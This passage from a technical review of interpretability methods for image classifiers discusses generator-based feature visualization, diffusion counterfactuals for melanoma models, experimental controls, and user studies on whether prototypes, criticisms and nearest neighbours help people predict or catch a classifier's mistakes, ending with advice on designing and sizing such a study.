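ProDG works with channels, each of which records how strongly one pattern is present at every position in an image. It first rotates the features so that each channel comes closer to standing for a single visual concept, and it reverses the rotation in the last layer, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. It then adjusts the numerical form of the text prompts for FLUX, a public image generator, to produce images with high purity:

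purity = (highest activity of the channel) / (length of the vector of all channels at that position)

If a network had only two channels, and their activities were 3 and 4 at the position where the second channel is most active, the second channel's purity would be 4/5 = 0.8.

The pictures are much easier to understand than static, but some of what they show comes from FLUX. ProDG starts each prompt from the name of an ImageNet class and penalizes large departures from it. If the prompt starts as "golden retriever", FLUX may draw grass because golden retrievers often stand on grass in its training data, and a viewer can't tell whether the grass matters to the classifier. The picture for a channel that responds to faint compression traces might also show an ordinary-looking dog. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's biases affect the results, and that it may fail on concepts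 it never learned. A simple check would be to generate pictures from the starting prompts and compare them with the optimized ones.

In the ImageNet user study, people had to distinguish explanations that started from suitable class names from those that started from random names, and 73% of their answers were correct. This shows that the pictures carry information about the class, but a realistic picture of the right class might do so even if the classifier used only part of the picture.

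In principle, generators can also change one property of an image at a time. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on skin photographs and gave it a separate setting for each of seven signs that doctors look for. They planned to raise one setting and see whether a classifier's melanoma logit rose.

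At first, about 80% of the test images had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. Colour alone could change the melanoma logit by an average of 0.84 to 2.49, depending on the classifier, so someone could have mistaken its effect for a response to a medical sign. Correcting the generator's starting noise reduced the share of images outside the range to between 7% and 13%. The settings also affected signs they were not meant to change. The pigmentation setting raised a second network's measure of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its measure of a different sign, a blue-white veil, by 7.2. Both problems are hard to notice by looking at a few convincing pictures.

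### Controls

The first control is to show people the same inputs. Kim and colleagues had 88 people classify images from their own collection and from the cue-conflict set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people's agreement about the cue-conflict images was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. People had recognized almost all the original texture pictures, so the style transfer had probably damaged the texture cue. Some of the 95.9% preference for shape may therefore have arisen because people could not make out the textures. In the images that Kim and colleagues made to show one cue clearly, agreement was 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape.

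People's accuracy also helps in judging how severe an alteration is. In the 2025 study, people kept 76% of their accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the shuffle had removed information that they needed too. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28%, and this difference shows that scrambling the parts reduced the network's accuracy more than people's.

The second control is to damage other cues by a comparable amount. No scale for comparing damage is perfect, so it makes sense to try several strengths and at least two ways of weakening each cue. If blurring hurts performance more than warping but less than shuffling, the result depends on the alterations and provides little evidence about shape and texture in general.

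A third control is to run the test on a classifier already known to use a particular feature. Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a single sign and checked whether their test identified it. Their first attempt failed because the training groups for the blue-white veil differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned to detect the vessels. After they matched the groups on the other signs, the test identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers.

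They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so these classifiers could not have learned anything about melanoma. Eleven of them responded more to the pigmentation setting than to any of the other three settings that worked well enough to compare. It therefore means little if a real melanoma classifier also responds most to pigmentation. The size of the response is more informative. It averaged 1.01 standard deviations of the logit for six real melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for those trained on shuffled labels.

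Finally, a claim about a type of network needs tests on several architectures and more than one way of training them. Modern training alone raised the share of accuracy that the ResNet-50 in the 2025 study kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the pigmentation response had a standard deviation of about 0.7 logits across networks with the same architecture trained from different random starts. Understanding one finished classifier doesn't require these comparisons, but the test has to be run on that classifier and on its own kind of data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, the networks for medical images depended more on colour and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

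## Checking whether examples help people understand a classifier

A test with altered inputs can show that a classifier relies on grass, but only a study with people can show whether a person would learn this from a page of example photographs. Such studies are rare. In their survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, Le and colleagues found only two studies that tested the explanations on people, and one of those had two participants.

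A study can measure whether people agree that an example is typical of its class, whether they can predict the classifier's answer, and whether they notice when that answer is wrong. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a network relies on grass to recognize dogs, and its six prototypes of "dog" all show dogs on lawns. People would probably agree that all six are good examples of dogs. But if asked how the network would classify a dog on a sofa, most would say "dog" and be wrong, because they can't tell from the six photographs that the grass matters.

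Someone who knows that the network associates grass with dogs can predict that it will call a blurry animal on a lawn a dog, but may still be unable to tell whether the animal is a dog. And anyone can see that a sharp photograph of a tabby does not show a dog, without knowing anything about the network. A study of how well people catch mistakes therefore needs a comparison group that sees no examples.

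### Agreement about typical examples

Carlini and colleagues checked their five difficulty scores against the judgement of 400 people, who assessed over 100,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each person saw grids of nine random images from one class, with the class name above, and picked either the most or the least representative image in each grid. The researchers mixed in questions with known answers to catch people clicking at random.

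People's choices tended to agree with all five scores. For example, 25% of the digits they picked as worst were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with the 10% expected if the score were unrelated to their judgement.

In a side study, 50 people saw identical grids. Agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% for random choice. The difference makes sense because a 9 among eight 3s stands out, while several of the 3s may be equally good. People's choice of the worst image is therefore the sharper test of a score. A score whose top image matched a person's choice of the best image in a quarter of grids would do about as well as another person. The participants did not see a network's answers, so these results concern only typicality.

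### Sorting new photographs

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) reported that the prototypes and criticisms chosen by MMD-critic were useful to participants in a pilot study. Stock and Cisse then compared several ways of choosing such examples. They showed online workers six classes, each represented by six images, and asked which class a new image belonged to. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

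| How the images were chosen | Six prototypes | Three prototypes and three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Steps an adversarial attack needs | 55.02 | 57.06 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18 | 50.64 |
| The network's confidence | 52.44 | 49.36 |

The paper states that adding criticisms "always" helps, but in its results, criticisms raised accuracy only for the adversarially chosen sets and lowered it for the other two.

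None of these changes is statistically significant, so it is still unclear whether criticisms help people. The paper gives a deviation of about 3.2 points for each percentage, roughly the standard error expected from 1,600 answers divided among seven conditions. The difference between two conditions therefore has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it would have to reach about 9 points to be significant. The seventh condition, six random images, scored 49.80%, so even the best set was only 7.3 points better than random. To detect a real effect of 2 points reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 10,000 answers per condition.

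The correct answer in this task was the image's class, not the network's prediction, so the task measures how well six images convey what a class contains. To measure how well people understand the network, researchers would ask them which class it chose and include images it got wrong.

### Predicting what a network responds to

Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly activated one part of a network and asked them to predict how that part would respond to other images. With synthetic images made by optimization, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural photographs. The advantage held for experts and non-experts and across most of the network's layers. This is a good reason to try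 real photographs first, although predicting the activity of one part of a network is easier than predicting the network's final answer.

Many studies instead ask people which explanation they prefer. Borycki and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rank three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. The average ranks were 1.85, 1.95 and 2.20, all close to the middle rank of 2. Participants could not see how the model had reached its decision, so they could only judge how plausible each explanation looked.

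Choosing examples by how plausible people find them can favour the wrong ones. *When more precision is worse* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Müller in which people rated an AI system's performance higher when the images explaining its answer closely replicated the scene. They rated it lower when the images varied in a less relevant feature, even though ignoring such a feature can make a classifier more robust. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but a convincing explanation of a wrong answer does harm.

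### Catching mistakes with nearest neighbours

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people catch a network's mistakes. The study showed 320 non-experts a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw only this information, while other groups also saw either a heatmap highlighting important regions of the photograph or the three training photographs from the predicted class that were most similar to it inside the network. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on ImageNet and on Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds.

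| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Neighbours gave the best result on ImageNet and nearly the worst on dogs, probably because they help only when people can see a mismatch between them and the photograph. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When it mistook one breed of dog for another, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, so people accepted the wrong label.

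The result for dogs also depends on which images the researchers chose. The harm came from adversarial examples, which made up a third of the images and which the network always got wrong. On natural photographs of dogs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, people shown neighbours were right 82.9% of the time. That was better than any other group, and slightly better than a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence, which was right 81.1% of the time.

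The network misclassified two thirds of the images, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group in the table scored on dogs. Before each question, everyone, including the group given no explanation, saw a definition of the predicted class and three training photographs that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The study therefore measured how much nearest neighbours help people who have already seen a few clear examples.

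### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. Most used bird photographs, and the researchers usually hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, people saw one explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct.

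The table shows the results for birds, in percent. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes like ProtoPNet's in a decision tree.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
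| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With ProtoTree, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. They understood how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly. A more likely cause than confusion about the tree is that the network's similarity ratings differed from the participants' ratings, with a correlation of only 0.06.

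The researchers attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but some participants may tend to say yes regardless of the explanation. The study had no group without explanations to test this, because people with neither labels nor explanations would have had no basis for answering. The difference between the first two columns is more informative, since a general tendency to say yes raises both. It is about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 5 for Grad-CAM.

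HIVE also shows that people can predict a network's answer without catching its mistakes. When the network explained by Grad-CAM was wrong, participants who were asked to identify its answer did so correctly 53.6% of the time. Those who were asked to identify the true species did so correctly 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the similarity values that prototype networks use. The second objection matters when testing whether people can follow the network's full calculation. But the HIVE researchers had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the originals overwhelming, and real users might too.

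An experiment by Stock and Cisse shows how easily researchers can mistake over-trust for success. They changed photographs slightly so that a network mislabelled them, then asked people whether the new label was relevant. People agreed with 22.01% of these labels when they saw the whole photograph, and with 30.80% when they saw only the regions that an explanation method had selected. Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the impact of the attack. The selected regions sometimes revealed an object that matched the label, but in other cases they left out context that would have shown the label to be wrong, and there the higher agreement means that people missed a mistake.

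### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Nearest neighbours are inherently weak at helping people catch a classifier's mistakes. If a network misreads a 4 as a 7, the most similar 7s are the ones that look most like that 4, so they make the mistake look reasonable. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tests an alternative. It picks training images from the predicted class that are close to the class's median image in the regions that matter most to the classifier.

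In one study, 98 English speakers judged a classifier's predictions for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours for each digit and the other saw three typical examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group with typical examples rated wrong predictions as less correct (2.49, compared with 2.83) and right predictions about the same (4.33 and 4.35). This group's judgements were right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group, and took 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

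This is the best recent evidence that prototypes can help people catch mistakes. The study used only clean, centred digits. It shows that typical examples work better than nearest neighbours, but not how much either helps, because it had no group without examples.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran a pilot study with 33 people using tasks adapted from HIVE. They compared their classifier, IsoPartFormer, with Grad-CAM and two other classifiers that explain their answers through parts of the image. IsoPartFormer processes each part of a bird separately, so that its explanation can credit a part only with evidence from that part. The table gives the results in percent, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right predictions that participants accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected.

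| Explanation | Choice matched the model's answer (chance 25) | Balanced accuracy in judging predictions (chance 50) | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 51.5 | 53.4 | 59.2 |
| ProtoViT | 46.5 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3 | 50.8 | 76.0 |

IsoPartFormer did best in the first column but was close to chance in the second, where Grad-CAM did best. Yet IsoPartFormer's explanations were by far the most faithful in the paper's automatic tests. The contribution it assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with at most 0.34 for the other part-based classifiers. An explanation can therefore describe a network accurately without helping people see when the network is wrong.

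The sample was small, and the 95% intervals for balanced accuracy overlap (44–63% for IsoPartFormer and 56–73% for Grad-CAM). The first column is also an indirect measure, because participants tried to pick the true species and the researchers counted how often their choices matched the model's.

Explanations do not always help experts either. Le and colleagues describe a study by Nicolson and colleagues in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw a prototype network's predictions, and finally saw its explanations as well. The explanations made them more confident but did not significantly change how much they relied on the network, and some did worse with explanations than without. This three-stage design is worth copying because it separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

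The recent studies suggest that people catch a classifier's mistakes best when they see examples typical of the predicted class rather than examples similar to the input. The studies are too few and too small to show how much examples help compared with no explanation.

### Designing a small study

Suppose someone wants to know whether six prototypes and six criticisms help people understand the classifier of cats and dogs.

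Asking people to predict the network's answers is a better test here than asking them to catch its mistakes, because they can see for themselves whether a photograph shows a cat. Participants first study the examples, each with the network's answer, then see new photographs without any help and predict what the network will answer. If the network is wrong on half of the new photographs, someone who ignores it and just names the animal will score 50%. Testing whether people catch mistakes would require classes that they cannot easily recognize, such as similar breeds.

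The study needs at least three groups. One sees no examples, one sees twelve random training photographs with the network's answers, and one sees the chosen twelve. The random group is needed to tell whether choosing the examples carefully makes any difference.

The network should classify half of the test photographs correctly and half incorrectly, and several people should check the labels beforehand. Stock and Cisse asked people about the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier. When they counted the network's label as correct if at least four out of five people accepted it, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%, so more than half of the mistakes were arguably acceptable answers. It also helps to report results for ordinary and adversarial photographs separately, because the effect of neighbours on judgements about dogs differed so much between them.

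If the study asks people to judge predictions, it should measure over-trust directly:

over-trust = (share of wrong predictions accepted with examples) − (share accepted without them)

Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose people without examples accept 80% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, while people with examples accept 90% and 55%. Over-trust is 15 percentage points. If the network is right 80% of the time, people judge its predictions correctly 76% of the time without examples and 81% with them. The examples seem to help, although people miss more mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the examples would lower people's accuracy from 70% to 67.5%.

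The number of people matters more than the total number of answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In HIVE, the share of wrong bird predictions that each participant judged correctly had a standard deviation of 24 to 36 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a study needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between groups. With 50 people per group, the difference would have to be about 17 points for the same chance of detection. Asking each person more questions reduces the spread, until they get tired.

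Three groups of 140 people would cost about $1,140 in wages at HIVE's rate of $12 an hour, if each person took the 13.6 minutes that HIVE's participants spent on ProtoPNet. HIVE says that the time and skill needed to design the study are usually a larger burden than the wages, and it provides its study materials for reuse.
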